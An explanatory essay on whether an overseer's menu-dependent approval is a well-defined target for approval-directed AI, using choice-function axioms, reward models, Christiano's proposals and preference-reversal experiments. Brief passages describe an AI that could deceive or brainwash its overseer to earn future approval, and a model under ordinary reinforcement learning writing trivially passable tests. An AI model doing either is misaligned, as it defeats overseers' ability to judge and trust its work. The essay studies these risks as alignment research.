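# Menu-Dependent Preferences and Whether an Overseer's Approval Is a Well-Defined Target for AI

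## Choice functions, consistency conditions and the question about approval

Approval-based alignment is a family of proposals for getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to act as people want. Developers build the system to take the action that a particular person or group, the overseer, would approve, rather than giving it an objective of its own, such as profit or the number of customers served. In the version that the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed, the system takes the action the overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it at length. Nobody has to write down in advance everything that matters, because the overseer's judgement covers cases as they come up.

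People's approval of an option often depends on what else is on offer, which challenges the proposal's assumption that there is a fact about what the overseer would approve. Suppose that an AI system looking after a company's software finds a fault overnight. It can wait until morning (W), patch the few faulty lines (P), or rewrite the whole component (R). When the overseer decides between waiting and patching, she approves waiting. When rewriting is also an option, she approves patching. Adding the rewrite reverses her verdict on the other two, even though she never approves the rewrite itself. Should an AI that does "what the overseer would approve" wait or patch?

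If the AI faces only lists that the overseer has already judged, it can look up her answer, which is to patch when the list has three options and to wait when it has two. Choosing is harder when it must apply her judgment of one list to another. For example, it may know that she approves patching from the list of three and then learn that a rewrite is impossible. Or it may have thousands of her pairwise comparisons and need to choose among twenty actions. In such cases it needs a fixed target, meaning one ranking or score of the options that holds for every list. Economists have worked out exactly when a person's choices allow such a ranking, in research on revealed preference that Paul Samuelson began in 1938.

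### Menus and choice functions

Let X be the finite set of all options under consideration. A menu is any non-empty subset S of X. A choice function C assigns to each menu S a non-empty set C(S) ⊆ S, which contains the options the person chooses from S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes the members of C(S) as the elements that a deliberating agent has not ruled out, so C(S) may have more than one member. For an overseer, C(S) is the set of options she approves when the menu is S, and if it contains two options, she is content with either.

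The definition requires an answer for every menu, including those the overseer will never meet. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, makes this an explicit postulate and cites Hans Herzberger's argument that, without it, choices might pass a consistency test only because the menus that would reveal an inconsistency are missing. The requirement fits the proposal about AI well enough, since "would approve" already covers hypothetical cases.

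In the software example the overseer's choices are as follows. The two right-hand columns give the choices that two possible rankings would produce.

| Menu | The overseer approves | Ranking W, P, R | Ranking P, W, R |
|---|---|---|---|
| {W, P} | W | W | P |
| {W, R} | W | W | W |
| {P, R} | P | P | P |
| {W, P, R} | P | W | P |

### The consistency conditions

Four conditions do most of the work in this literature. The Greek labels are Amartya Sen's.

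Contraction consistency, or property alpha, concerns menus that shrink. If the overseer chooses an option from a large menu, she also chooses it from any smaller menu that still contains it:

if x ∈ S ⊆ T and x ∈ C(T), then x ∈ C(S).

Alpha rests on the idea that an option good enough to be chosen over many alternatives should also be chosen when only some of those alternatives are available. For example, the champion of a whole league should also be the champion of her own division.

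Gamma and beta concern menus that grow. By gamma, if the overseer chooses an option from each of several menus, she chooses it from their union. For two menus:

if x ∈ C(S) and x ∈ C(T), then x ∈ C(S ∪ T).

Beta applies where she has chosen two options together. If she approves both x and y from a menu, then on any larger menu she either approves both or rejects both:

if x, y ∈ C(S) and S ⊆ T, then x ∈ C(T) if and only if y ∈ C(T).

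The weak axiom of revealed preference, usually shortened to WARP, covers shrinking and growing menus at once. When a menu shrinks but keeps at least one of the options she chose, she must choose exactly those of her earlier choices that remain:

if S ⊆ T and C(T) ∩ S ≠ ∅, then C(S) = C(T) ∩ S.

Kenneth Arrow gave Samuelson's axiom this form in 1959. It is equivalent to alpha and beta together, a result the Stanford Encyclopedia credits to Sen's 1971 work.

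### What goes wrong with wait, patch and rewrite

The overseer's approvals violate alpha. She approves P from {W, P, R}, so alpha requires her to approve P from the smaller menu {W, P}, which still contains P, but she approves only W from that menu.

Her approvals also violate gamma. She approves W from both {W, P} and {W, R}, so gamma requires her to approve W from their union, {W, P, R}, but she approves only P from that menu.

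Beta survives, but only because it has nothing to act on: the overseer never approves two options at once. WARP fails, since alpha is part of it. (Tyson uses a stronger relative of beta, which these choices do break. Under it, if any option she chose from the small menu is still among her choices on the large one, or any rejected option from the small menu has become a choice there, all her earlier choices must be among them as well. The two versions coincide once alpha holds.)

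It follows that no ranking produces the four choices. Her choices from the pairs rank the options W, P, R, but anyone with that ranking would choose W from all three. The problem remains even if her comparisons need not form an orderly ranking. Suppose she compares options two at a time, in a way that does not vary with the menu, and chooses whatever nothing else on the menu beats. Since she rejects P when W is the only alternative, W beats P. W still beats P when R is added to the menu, so she could not choose P from all three.

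WARP guarantees both that choices from pairs form a ranking and that this ranking explains the choices from larger menus. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2023) separates these two properties. The first can hold without the second, as it does here, so an observer who showed the overseer only pairs would find her consistent and miss the pattern.

Changing one row of the table would be enough to restore a ranking. The ranking W, P, R would fit every row if she had approved W from the full menu, and P, W, R would if she had approved P from {W, P}. No other single-row change would work, and these two put waiting and patching in opposite orders. We cannot tell from the choices alone which row, if either, is anomalous. Sen has defended choices that reverse in this way between {W, P} and {W, P, R} as perfectly reasonable. Bossert and Suzumura (2008)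 try to reconcile his argument with the standard theory in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*.

In Tyson's model, the overseer's choices cannot be explained by the longer menu being harder to take in and causing her to overlook her preference for W over P. The model allows a person to miss more of her preferences as the number of options grows, but any preference she notices on a large menu she also notices on a smaller one containing the same two options. Tyson proves that choices fit this model exactly when they satisfy gamma, which the overseer's choices violate. Overlooking her preference for W over P might lead her to approve P alongside W, but it would not lead her to reject W. To reject W, she must notice that she prefers another option on the full menu. She would then also notice that preference when choosing between W and that option alone, yet she chose W from that pair.

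### When a fixed target exists

Two theorems turn these observations into a general test. Both assume a finite set of options and a choice from every non-empty menu.

The earlier argument used the weakest kind of fixed target, a menu-independent relation, which is a single list of which options beat which. Such a relation explains a choice function when C(S) always consists of the options in S that nothing else in S beats. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (Brandt and Harrenstein, 2009) states Sen's 1971 theorem that a choice function can be explained this way if and only if it satisfies alpha and gamma.

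For one half of the proof, suppose the overseer chooses exactly the options that nothing else on the menu beats. If nothing on a large menu beats x, nothing on a smaller part of that menu does either, which gives alpha. If nothing in S or in T beats x, nothing in S ∪ T does, which gives gamma. For the other half, define x as at least as good as y when x ∈ C({x, y}). If the overseer chooses x from a menu S, then by alpha she chooses it from every pair made up of x and another member of S, so nothing in S beats it. Conversely, if she chooses x from every one of those pairs, combining the pairs by repeated use of gamma shows that she also chooses x from S.

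Gamma is needed as well as alpha. Suppose another overseer approves both options in any pair but only W from the full menu. Her choices satisfy alpha but violate gamma, because she approves P from {W, P} and from {P, R} but rejects it from their union. No menu-independent relation can therefore explain her choices.

Such a relation can still be awkward for an AI to follow, because it need not be transitive. Schenone gives the example of a traveller who chooses Amsterdam over Brussels but would accept either option when choosing between Korea and one of the cities. When all three are available, the traveller accepts Amsterdam or Korea. These choices satisfy alpha and gamma, and a single relation explains them, in which Amsterdam beats Brussels and Korea neither beats nor loses to either city. But no set of scores fits, because Korea would need the same score as both cities, while Amsterdam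 needs a higher score than Brussels. The choices violate beta, since the traveller accepts both Brussels and Korea when they are the only options, but accepts Korea and not Brussels when Amsterdam is added.

The second theorem is that a complete and transitive ranking, in which every two options are comparable and ties are allowed, explains a choice function if and only if alpha and beta hold. Brandt and Harrenstein credit Arrow with the equivalent result for WARP. Tyson adds that on a finite set the same conditions are necessary and sufficient for some numerical score to be highest for exactly the options chosen from each menu.

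A ranking implies beta because two options chosen together must tie, so any option on a larger menu that ranks above one also ranks above the other. For the converse, suppose that, judging by her choices from pairs, x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z. She must choose something from {x, y, z}.

- If she chooses y, alpha says she also chooses y from {x, y}. She chooses x from that pair as well, so by beta she chooses x from all three.
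- If she chooses z, the same reasoning applied to {y, z} shows that she chooses y from all three, and therefore x.

Either way, or if she chose x to begin with, x is among her choices from the full menu. By alpha, x is then among her choices from {x, z}, so the relation is transitive. A similar argument shows that the ranking yields the right choices on every menu S. Let x be an option in S that is at least as good as everything else in S, and let y be any option she chooses from S. By alpha, y is among her choices from {x, y}. So is x, because it is at least as good as y. By beta, x is then among her choices from S.

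The test is even simpler for an overseer who always chooses exactly one option. Beta applies only when she chooses more than one, and Tyson shows that alpha alone then guarantees a ranking. Whether her approval is a fixed target therefore depends only on whether she ever chooses an option from a menu but rejects it when other options are removed.

### Three conditions called independence of irrelevant alternatives

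Much of the AI literature discusses these matters as independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). That name covers several conditions that differ in substance, and an argument about one often fails for another.

In work on individual choice, IIA often means alpha, and lecture slides from Columbia University list it as another name for that axiom. IIA in this sense fails in the software example because adding R changes the overseer's choice from W to P.

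The psychologist Duncan Luce's condition is about probabilities. Let P(x | S) be the probability that someone chooses x from the menu S. Luce's IIA requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever else is available:

P(x | S) / P(y | S) = P(x | T) / P(y | T), for all menus S and T containing both x and y.

If every option always has some chance of being chosen, Luce's condition holds exactly when each option x has a score v(x) such that P(x | S) equals e^v(x) divided by the sum of e^v(y) over all options y in S. Statisticians call this the logit model. Unless stated otherwise, "IIA" below means Luce's condition.

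Luce's condition can fail even when nobody's preferences change. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with guesses at a person's favourite pet. Half the population likes dogs and half likes cats, so "dog" and "cat" each get half the choices when they are the only options. If "feline" is added, dog lovers still choose "dog", while cat lovers split evenly between "cat" and "feline". The odds of "dog" against "cat" go from 1:1 to 2:1, although every individual has a stable ranking and satisfies alpha, beta and gamma. A logit model that gives the three words equal scores would predict that each gets a third of the choices, even though half the population still chooses "dog". So a violation of Luce's condition in pooled data does not show that any overseer's approval depends on the menu.

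Conversely, someone whose definite choices break WARP also breaks Luce's choice axiom, which is equivalent to constant odds. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* that random choice satisfies the axiom if and only if the options chosen with positive probability obey WARP and the probabilities among them agree from menu to menu in the way that conditional probabilities do. In the software example, the odds of W against P change from certainty for W on the pair to certainty for P on the full menu.

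Arrow's IIA belongs to the theory of voting. It applies to a rule that combines many people's rankings into one, and it holds the set of options fixed while people's preferences vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that the collective ranking of x against y must depend only on how each person ranks x against y, not on how anyone ranks either of them against a third option. Arrow may have helped to blur the distinction between this condition and consistency across menus. He motivated the condition with a candidate who dies after the poll, which sounds like a change of menu, and scholars still disagree about whether he confused the two requirements.

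Arrow's condition matters when the overseer is a group. Suppose the group has three members, with rankings W > P > R, P > R > W, and R > W > P. They compare options two at a time by majority vote, a rule that satisfies Arrow's IIA. W defeats P by two votes to one, P defeats R, and R defeats W. Whichever option the group approves from the full menu, it rejects that option in some pair, so its choices break alpha. This is Condorcet's paradox, and it makes the group's approval menu-dependent even though each member's ranking is fixed.

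### Reward models

The most familiar way to turn human judgement into a target for a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Xu and colleagues describe three steps. First, people see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer. The developers then use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any response to a prompt a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that it tends to produce high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. In the standard version, the developers fit the scores with the logit model, which imposes Luce's condition.

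A score of this kind is a fixed target because the reward model computes it without considering the rival responses, using only the prompt and the response. A reward model trained on the software overseer's choices from pairs would score W above P and P above R, and it would fit those data with no sign of a problem. To make P the most probable choice from the full menu, it would have to score P above W, but then it would predict the wrong choice from {W, P}.

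## Different meanings of "what the overseer would approve"

Christiano's proposal leaves the form of approval more open than a reward model does. His essay *Approval directed agents*, on the website Arbital, describes a human overseer, Hugh, and an AI, Arthur. Arthur cannot be sure how Hugh would rate each action, so it chooses the one with the highest expected rating.

Because the rating is hypothetical, Hugh can oversee many agents at once, and Arthur can use the rating Hugh would give after hours of thought, with assistants, or with hindsight. But Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them, so the weaker judge limits the quality of its decisions. Christiano accepts this limit partly because he expects mistakes to be mild. If Hugh would rate actions carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly, whereas an AI with a slightly wrong goal might work against its users.

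The timing of the judgement also matters. *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026) describes an AI that seeks a high rating from its overseer in the future, and so could gain by deceiving or brainwashing her. If the overseer's present self judges each plan instead, a plan to brainwash her would get a low rating. Byrnes adds that an AI would probably need billions or trillions of such judgements, far more than people could supply, so it would have to rely on a learned substitute for the overseer. The substitute must generalise from a sample of her judgements to menus she has never seen, and how well it can do this depends on the kind of judgement it learned.

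Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested a later version of the idea in *MONA*. They trained agents to maximise the immediate reward for each step plus the overseer's approval of that step, ignoring what later steps would earn. In one task, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning led it to write tests that were trivial to pass, but training on approval did not. The paper accepts human scores, human preferences and tournaments, among others, as sources of approval. These require different judgments from the overseer, and the judgments may not agree.

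### Two rating rules in one proposal

Christiano's essay contains two rules for Hugh's ratings. In the first, Arthur predicts, for each action, how good Hugh would say it is on a scale from 0 to 1 if he had a few hours to think. In the second, which comes later in the essay, Christiano says that Hugh should give higher ratings to actions with better expected consequences, and that in simple environments he can give the best action 1 and all the others 0.

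The answer to "how good is this action?" might not depend on what else Arthur could do, but a rating under the best-gets-1 rule does, because "best" means the best of the available actions. Under this rule, the software overseer would give waiting 1 and patching 0 if those were the only options, but patching 1 and waiting 0 if a rewrite were also possible.

An AI's choices can be consistent even when the overseer's ratings shift with the menu. Suppose she had the fixed ranking P, W, R. Waiting would get 1 from {W, R} and 0 from {W, P, R}, yet an AI that took the highest-rated option would follow her ranking every time. Under the best-gets-1 rule, the AI chooses what she would choose, so its choices fit a ranking or violate alpha whenever hers do. Christiano makes the related observation that if Arthur knew exactly what Hugh would say, it would just be doing what Hugh instructs.

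### Five readings and what each guarantees

"She would approve it" can mean at least five things. The last column of the table shows what each meaning implies if the AI can wait, patch or rewrite, and the overseer scores these options in isolation at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3.

| Reading | What the overseer provides | Conditions guaranteed | Result on the full menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated score | A number for each option, without sight of the others | Alpha, beta and gamma | Wait |
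| Score with the menu in view | A number for each option, having seen them all | None | Patch, if her scores match her choice |
| Yes-or-no approval | A pass or fail for each option | Alpha, beta and gamma if the threshold is fixed, otherwise none | Wait, with a threshold of 0.55 |
| Choice from the menu | The option or options she would take | None | Patch |
| Proposal against a challenger | A verdict on a proposal that a rival system disputes | Depends on what she compares the proposal with | Wait, if she judges each pair on its own |

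Suppose each option x gets a score v(x) in isolation, and the AI chooses whichever options in the menu have the highest score. The scores rank all the options, with ties allowed, so by the two theorems in the previous section, the AI's choices satisfy alpha, beta and gamma.

The proof assumes nothing about the overseer's own choices. Even if they were erratic, an AI that followed her isolated scores would still have a complete and transitive ranking, so the AI's consistency is no evidence that she has such a ranking. The proof does require the AI's estimates of the scores to stay the same from menu to menu. If the AI learns something about the fault from seeing that a rewrite is available, its estimates may change, and so may its choices.

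When the overseer scores options with the whole menu in view, the score becomes v(x, S), and no consistency condition is guaranteed to hold. Any choice function C can arise this way, since she could give 1 to every option in C(S) and 0 to the rest. But some menu dependence is harmless because it changes the scores without changing their order, as when a teacher marks on a curve. If seeing the rewrite made the overseer lower her scores for waiting and patching by the same amount, the AI's choice between them would not change.

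Under yes-or-no approval, the overseer approves every option that meets some standard. If the standard is a fixed threshold score, whether she approves an option does not depend on the other options, so alpha, beta and gamma all hold. But she may approve nothing, which the definition of a choice function rules out, or several options, which leaves the AI without a way to pick one. With the scores above, she would approve both waiting and patching at a threshold of 0.4, and nothing at 0.7. The standard can also be an option instead of a number. Bossert and Suzumura (2007) analyse choices judged against a reference alternative, such as the status quo. An overseer whose standard is the status quo would approve anything at least as good as leaving things alone.

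A threshold that moves with the menu can break all three conditions. In one of Tyson's examples, four options have values of 0, 1, 2 and 3. With all four available, the threshold is 1, so the person accepts the top three. Without the worst option, the threshold rises to 3 and the person accepts only the best, which violates alpha. But no moving threshold can reproduce the software overseer's choices. To approve only waiting from {W, P}, she must score waiting above patching. Waiting then reaches any threshold that patching reaches on the full menu, so she can never approve patching alone.

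So far, the software example has taken "what the overseer would approve" to mean what the overseer would choose from the menu. This reading guarantees only the properties that the overseer's choices happen to satisfy. In another essay on Arbital, Christiano distinguishes between AIs that take the action the user would most approve of, those that take the action the user would tell them to take, and those that take the action the user would prefer. The software overseer would tell the AI to patch, even though waiting has the highest isolated score.

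### Scoring a proposal against a challenger

In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano replaces the hypothetical rating with a procedure that developers could program. A learning system, A, proposes an action, and most of the time the AI simply takes it. Occasionally a second system, B, first decides whether to challenge the proposal. If B does not challenge it, the AI takes the action and B's payoff is 0.

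If B challenges, a human operator reviews the proposal with the help of other AI assistants. She gives A a payoff of 1 if the action seems like a good proposal and −1 if it doesn't, and she gives B a payoff of 1 if the challenge was appropriate and −1 if it wasn't. A then has to propose a new action. If B expects the operator to uphold a challenge with probability p, its expected payoff from challenging is 2p − 1, so it gains by challenging only when p is above one half.

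B only says whether it objects, without suggesting a better action. So what the operator means by a good proposal determines whether her verdict depends on the menu. If she holds proposals to a fixed standard, her verdict is yes-or-no approval with a fixed threshold. If she means that nothing better was available, she is choosing from the menu, and the AI inherits any inconsistency in her choices.

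*Optimizing with comparisons* describes a version in which a critic can make a counterproposal, and then a simpler scheme in which the overseer only compares pairs of actions. A function C(a, b) is positive when she considers a better than b and negative when she considers a worse. A learning system plays both sides of a game in which each side tries to produce the action she prefers. If the comparisons come from a score, so that C(a, b) = v(a) − v(b), the system ends up with the highest-scoring action.

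Comparisons need not come from a score. If they contain no cycles and do not change with the menu, at least one option is unbeaten. Approving all the unbeaten options satisfies alpha and gamma, but it can violate beta, as the traveller choosing between Amsterdam, Brussels and Korea did. If the comparisons run in a cycle, every option loses to another. For this case Christiano proposes the game's minimax equilibrium, a way of choosing, possibly at random, that no other way of choosing can be expected to beat. In the group whose majority prefers W to P, P to R, and R to W, the equilibrium chooses each option with probability one third if every win counts equally. Patching (P) is then sometimes chosen from the full menu but never from {W, P}, where waiting (W) always wins, so alpha fails. Christiano thinks the equilibrium is acceptable for most of the uses he has in mind, because no single alternative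 reliably does better than an action it includes.

In pairwise comparisons, the software overseer prefers waiting to both patching and rewriting, so there is no cycle and the scheme leads the AI to wait. But this result assumes that she compares waiting with patching as if they were the only two options. If she remembers that a rewrite is also possible, she may prefer patching, as she does when choosing from all three.

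### Is waiting or patching what she approves?

Waiting and patching could each be described as what the overseer would approve. If she scores each action in isolation, Christiano's procedure recommends waiting, and no other rule would earn higher scores. But if she looked at the full menu and saw that the AI had waited, she would say that it should have patched.

Christiano's advice that better consequences should earn a higher rating leaves open whether the overseer's ratings may change with the menu. If she prefers patching on the full menu for a reason unrelated to consequences, then under this advice she should disregard that reason. But if she believes that patching does more good when a rewrite is also possible, she can follow the advice and still rate patching differently on different menus.

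Her choice from the full menu is better evidence of what she wants done tonight, because she knows all the options when she chooses. The scores she gives each option in isolation are easier to apply to new menus, but for this overseer they give the wrong answer on a menu she has already seen.

The readings differ mainly when all the options are reasonable. *Abstract approval-direction* discusses an AI that considers taking its user's brain apart to find out what the user wants. The user would score that action very low, place it below any sensible threshold, and never choose it over an ordinary alternative.

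Menus with only bad options are an exception. The best-gets-1 rule still gives one option a perfect rating, so the AI has no sign that anything is wrong. If each option were scored in isolation, every rating would be low, and the AI could stop and ask. Christiano wants Hugh to encourage this in high-stakes settings by sometimes making Arthur consult him before acting.

### The bridge

Christiano uses a scale from 0 to 1 because Arthur is usually unsure what Hugh would say. He illustrates the danger of the best-gets-1 rule with a bridge. Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse if Arthur drives across, and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Suppose the alternative is a slightly longer detour. Under the best-gets-1 rule, crossing gets 1 if the bridge would hold, and the detour gets 1 if it would collapse. The lower half of the table uses ratings that reflect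 how good each outcome is.

| Action and rating rule | Bridge sound (99%) | Bridge would collapse (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross, best-gets-1 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Detour, best-gets-1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Cross, rated by outcome | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Detour, rated by outcome | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Under best-gets-1, Arthur crosses because the rule leads it to take the action most likely to be optimal, regardless of how much worse a collapse is than a short delay. Rating by outcome corrects this. Arthur then takes the detour if its rating is above 0.99, which means the delay is less than 1% as bad as a collapse.

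This repair needs a scale that does not depend on the menu. Suppose that Hugh starts from the outcome ratings but stretches them to fill the scale, so that the best available action always gets 1 and the worst 0. With two options this is the best-gets-1 rule again, and Arthur crosses. Now add a third option, driving into the river, which rates 0 whatever the condition of the bridge. If the bridge is sound, crossing gets 1, the detour 0.995 and the river 0. If the bridge would collapse, the detour gets 1 and the other two get 0. The expected rating of the detour is now

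0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.99505,

while crossing still has 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour. It chooses the detour from three options but rejects it when the river is removed, which violates alpha. Hugh's values have not changed. Whoever decides which options to list can therefore change what Arthur does by adding one that nobody would take.

The stretching is a problem because Arthur averages ratings over the possible conditions of the bridge. That average makes sense only if a difference of 0.1 matters as much when the bridge is sound as when it is not. Doubling every rating on a menu would be harmless, but fixing the ends of the scale to the best and worst options is not, because which options those are, and how far apart they are, depends on whether the bridge is sound.

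Christiano also suggests a repair that does not need a common scale. Hugh can give 1 to the action that was best given what Arthur knew, which here is the detour, even if Hugh knows that the bridge is sound. This works for an overseer whose approval depends on the menu, since she still only has to pick the best option. *Abstract approval-direction* makes a similar point about what a rater needs to know. To guide an AI that must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, the rater does not have to find out where the diamond is. She only has to judge which box is more likely to contain it on the AI's evidence. (With the boxes, best-gets-1 would do no harm even if she did know. If the evidence favours one box by 70% to 30%, the expected ratings are 0.7 and 0.3, and the likelier box is the right choice because both mistakes cost the same.)

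Even if Hugh judges Arthur's actions by what Arthur knew, Arthur may be unable to predict his verdict. For instance, it may not know how Hugh weighs delay against danger, and then it is again averaging possible ratings of 1 and 0. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably use both repairs.

An overseer could rate actions on a common scale and still let her ratings depend on the menu. She might give waiting 0.6 and patching 0.5 when they are the only options, and swap the two scores when a rewrite is also an option. The AI would then need a separate set of scores for every menu, and twenty actions can form more than a million menus.

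### Can a score be isolated?

Arthur's question about Hugh presupposes that Hugh understands the current situation, which includes knowing what one could do in it. An overseer who spends hours evaluating a software patch will probably find out whether a rewrite is possible. If that changes her opinion of patching, her score for it is not isolated from the alternatives, even though nobody showed her a menu.

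In *Optimizing with comparisons*, Christiano imagines himself as the rater and finds that his evaluation depends on "what the alternative actions were". He adds that a rater with unlimited time could list the possible actions before scoring any of them. *Abstract approval-direction* nevertheless writes approval as V(a), a function of the action alone. This notation works within a single decision, because every action belongs to the same menu, but it is misleading when an AI applies the same V to a decision with different options.

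A developer could hide the menu from the overseer, but the overseer would still have to compare each action with some alternative. Waiting until morning seems acceptable if she assumes nobody could fix the fault sooner, and negligent if she assumes a patch would take five minutes. Farquhar and colleagues define approval as the overseer's estimate of how much an action improves future prospects, and that estimate also requires a point of comparison.

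How much this matters depends on what she compares the actions with. If she measures every action on a menu against the same baseline, she subtracts the same amount from each score, so the order of the actions stays the same. This holds even if the baseline changes from menu to menu, although that would affect which actions pass a fixed threshold.

She may instead compare different actions with different alternatives. Suppose she compares waiting with never fixing the fault, and patching with a perfect rewrite. Each action still has one score, so the AI's choices satisfy alpha and beta, but waiting may outscore patching only because she compared it with something worse. If the real menu influences which alternatives she imagines, the choices are no longer guaranteed to satisfy alpha and beta. A fault report that mentions how long a rewrite would take could be enough to influence her.

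Developers who use AI models as judges often have them compare responses instead of scoring each one alone. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that most evaluations of AI responses compare two at a time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, as judges. Their average scores for two sets of responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, yet they still picked winners when they saw the responses in pairs. On many questions where the scores were almost equal, the winner changed when the judge repeated the comparison, so some of these verdicts may reflect the demand to pick a winner more than any real difference in quality. However, *MENLO* (2025) tested AI judges on responses in 47 languages and found that they scored responses more accurately when they saw two side by side.

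## The view that menu-dependent approval is error over a fixed ranking

The software overseer approves waiting when the menu is {W, P} and patching when it is {W, P, R}. She may have made a mistake on one of the two menus. If so, the ranking she would follow without the mistake is still a fixed target for the AI.

Economists often treat inconsistent choices this way. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call the approach preference purification, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman. The economist works out what a person would have chosen if she had reasoned well, and counts that as her preference. One proposal the paper reviews addresses a problem close to the AI's. A physician must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave conflicting answers to a survey about hypothetical treatments. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades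 and Wakker (2001) suggested that the physician fit the answers with a model that allows for common distortions, such as giving losses extra weight. The physician then removes the distortions from the model and uses the rest to choose a treatment.

### Why a rejected option should make no difference

The classical argument for consistency is based on what each option would lead to. If the overseer waits, the fault stays until morning, and if she patches, a few lines of code change tonight. Neither result depends on whether she could also have ordered a rewrite. Her reasons for preferring waiting to patching therefore still hold when a rewrite is possible but she turns it down.

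Hausman's definition of preference supports the same conclusion. As Infante and colleagues report it, a person prefers x to y if she ranks x above y after thinking about everything she considers relevant to the comparison, so a change in something irrelevant cannot reverse her ranking. But the argument works only if the rewrite is irrelevant, and in Amartya Sen's counterexamples the other options do matter.

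Another argument is that inconsistent people can be led, one acceptable step at a time, to results they reject. The standard example is the money pump, in which someone who prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x pays a little for each swap and ends up with the option she started with. The software overseer is safe from this version, because her choices from pairs contain no cycle.

Someone who can change the menu can exploit her. Suppose she has scheduled the patch while a contractor is also offering a rewrite. When the contractor withdraws the offer, she prefers to wait, so she pays a small fee to cancel the patch. The contractor then renews the offer, and she pays a second fee to reinstate the patch. She approved of every step, but she has paid two fees to end up with the plan she started with.

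This threat is weaker than it looks, since she could foresee the trick and refuse to pay. It also assumes that patching is the same option to her whether or not a rewrite is on offer, which an overseer who thinks the rewrite matters would deny. And if she does accept that she has made a mistake, she can't tell from the argument which verdict is wrong, because correcting either one would stop the pump.

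### What people do when they see their own reversals

The statistician Leonard Savage found that his own choices between gambles broke an axiom he had proposed. He redescribed the gambles as prizes on numbered tickets and decided that most of the tickets were irrelevant to the choice. He then reversed one of his preferences and wrote that he had corrected an error.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people would do the same. Their 110 subjects were mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. In the first part, the subjects saw eighteen rules for choosing between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Six were standard axioms, including alpha, which Nielsen and Rehbeck call IIA, six were the opposites of those axioms, and six were distractors. Under the opposite of IIA, someone who chose p from {p, q, r} would choose q from {p, q}.

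For each rule, subjects decided whether to have it applied to their choices. If IIA was randomly selected for payment, a subject would choose from three lotteries and then face two of them, including the one she had just chosen. If she had adopted the rule, she would automatically get the same lottery again. Otherwise she would make the second choice herself. Of the subjects, 83% adopted IIA and 12% adopted its opposite.

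In the second part, subjects chose between actual lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked to provoke violations. One IIA question offered a 40% chance of $6 or a 20% chance of $10. Another added a 20% chance of $7. The $7 lottery is plainly worse than the $10 one, but it can make the $10 one look better. Someone who picks the $6 lottery from the pair and the $10 lottery from all three violates IIA in the same way as the software overseer. Of the subjects who had adopted IIA, 38% broke it at least once.

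In the last part, subjects saw each rule they had adopted next to the choices that broke it. They could change either choice, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. The table shows what they did.

| Response to a conflict | IIA (63 conflicts) | Opposite of IIA (42 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lottery choices to fit the rule | 78% | 14% |
| Dropped the rule and kept the choices | 2% | 43% |
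| Left the conflict in place | 19% | 38% |
| Other changes | 2% | 5% |

The way subjects treated the opposite rule makes it hard to argue that they were just obeying whatever rule was on the screen. IIA also did better than most of the other axioms. Across all six, subjects changed their lottery choices in 47% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 13%. In another version of the experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck charged subjects $1 to choose for themselves instead of following a rule. Those subjects changed their lottery choices in 41 of 65 conflicts with IIA and never dropped the rule.

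A replication found a much weaker effect. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, tested IIA online with 451 people. 78% adopted IIA, but 51% adopted its opposite, so at least 29% adopted two rules that nobody can follow together. People who had broken IIA corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. Calculated the same way, the original experiment's figures were 71% and 17%. Bayle and colleagues think inattention online may explain part of the drop. They also reanalysed the original data and found that people's revisions favoured the axiom over its opposite for only two of the six axioms, IIA and transitivity.

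There is fair evidence that many people regard breaking alpha as a mistake, at least with lotteries. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments on the question since 2010. Lotteries are also the easiest case for the mistake view, because subjects can see the odds and prizes and so learn nothing new about two lotteries when a third is added. An overseer comparing two ways to repair software might learn a good deal about them from seeing a third.

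### Prescribing consistency to an AI

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* that if people endorse consistency but often fail to achieve it, an AI that learns from their choices will also learn their failures. They distinguish empirical alignment, which takes observed human behaviour as its target, from prescriptive alignment, which starts from axioms fixed in advance, and they class RLHF as empirical. In their view, people are reasonably good at stating rational axioms but bad at acting on them, often because they lose track when there are many options.

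Their main example is transitivity. In a method that Jansen and colleagues proposed in 2022, a person compares options two at a time. After each answer, a program fills in every comparison that follows by transitivity and skips those questions, so the final ranking cannot contain a cycle.

Rodemann and colleagues do not extend this method to menus of different sizes, but alpha makes the extension easy. Suppose the AI first asks the software overseer about pairs. She prefers waiting to patching and patching to rewriting, so by transitivity she also prefers waiting to rewriting. The AI stops with the ranking W, P, R, without asking about the full menu.

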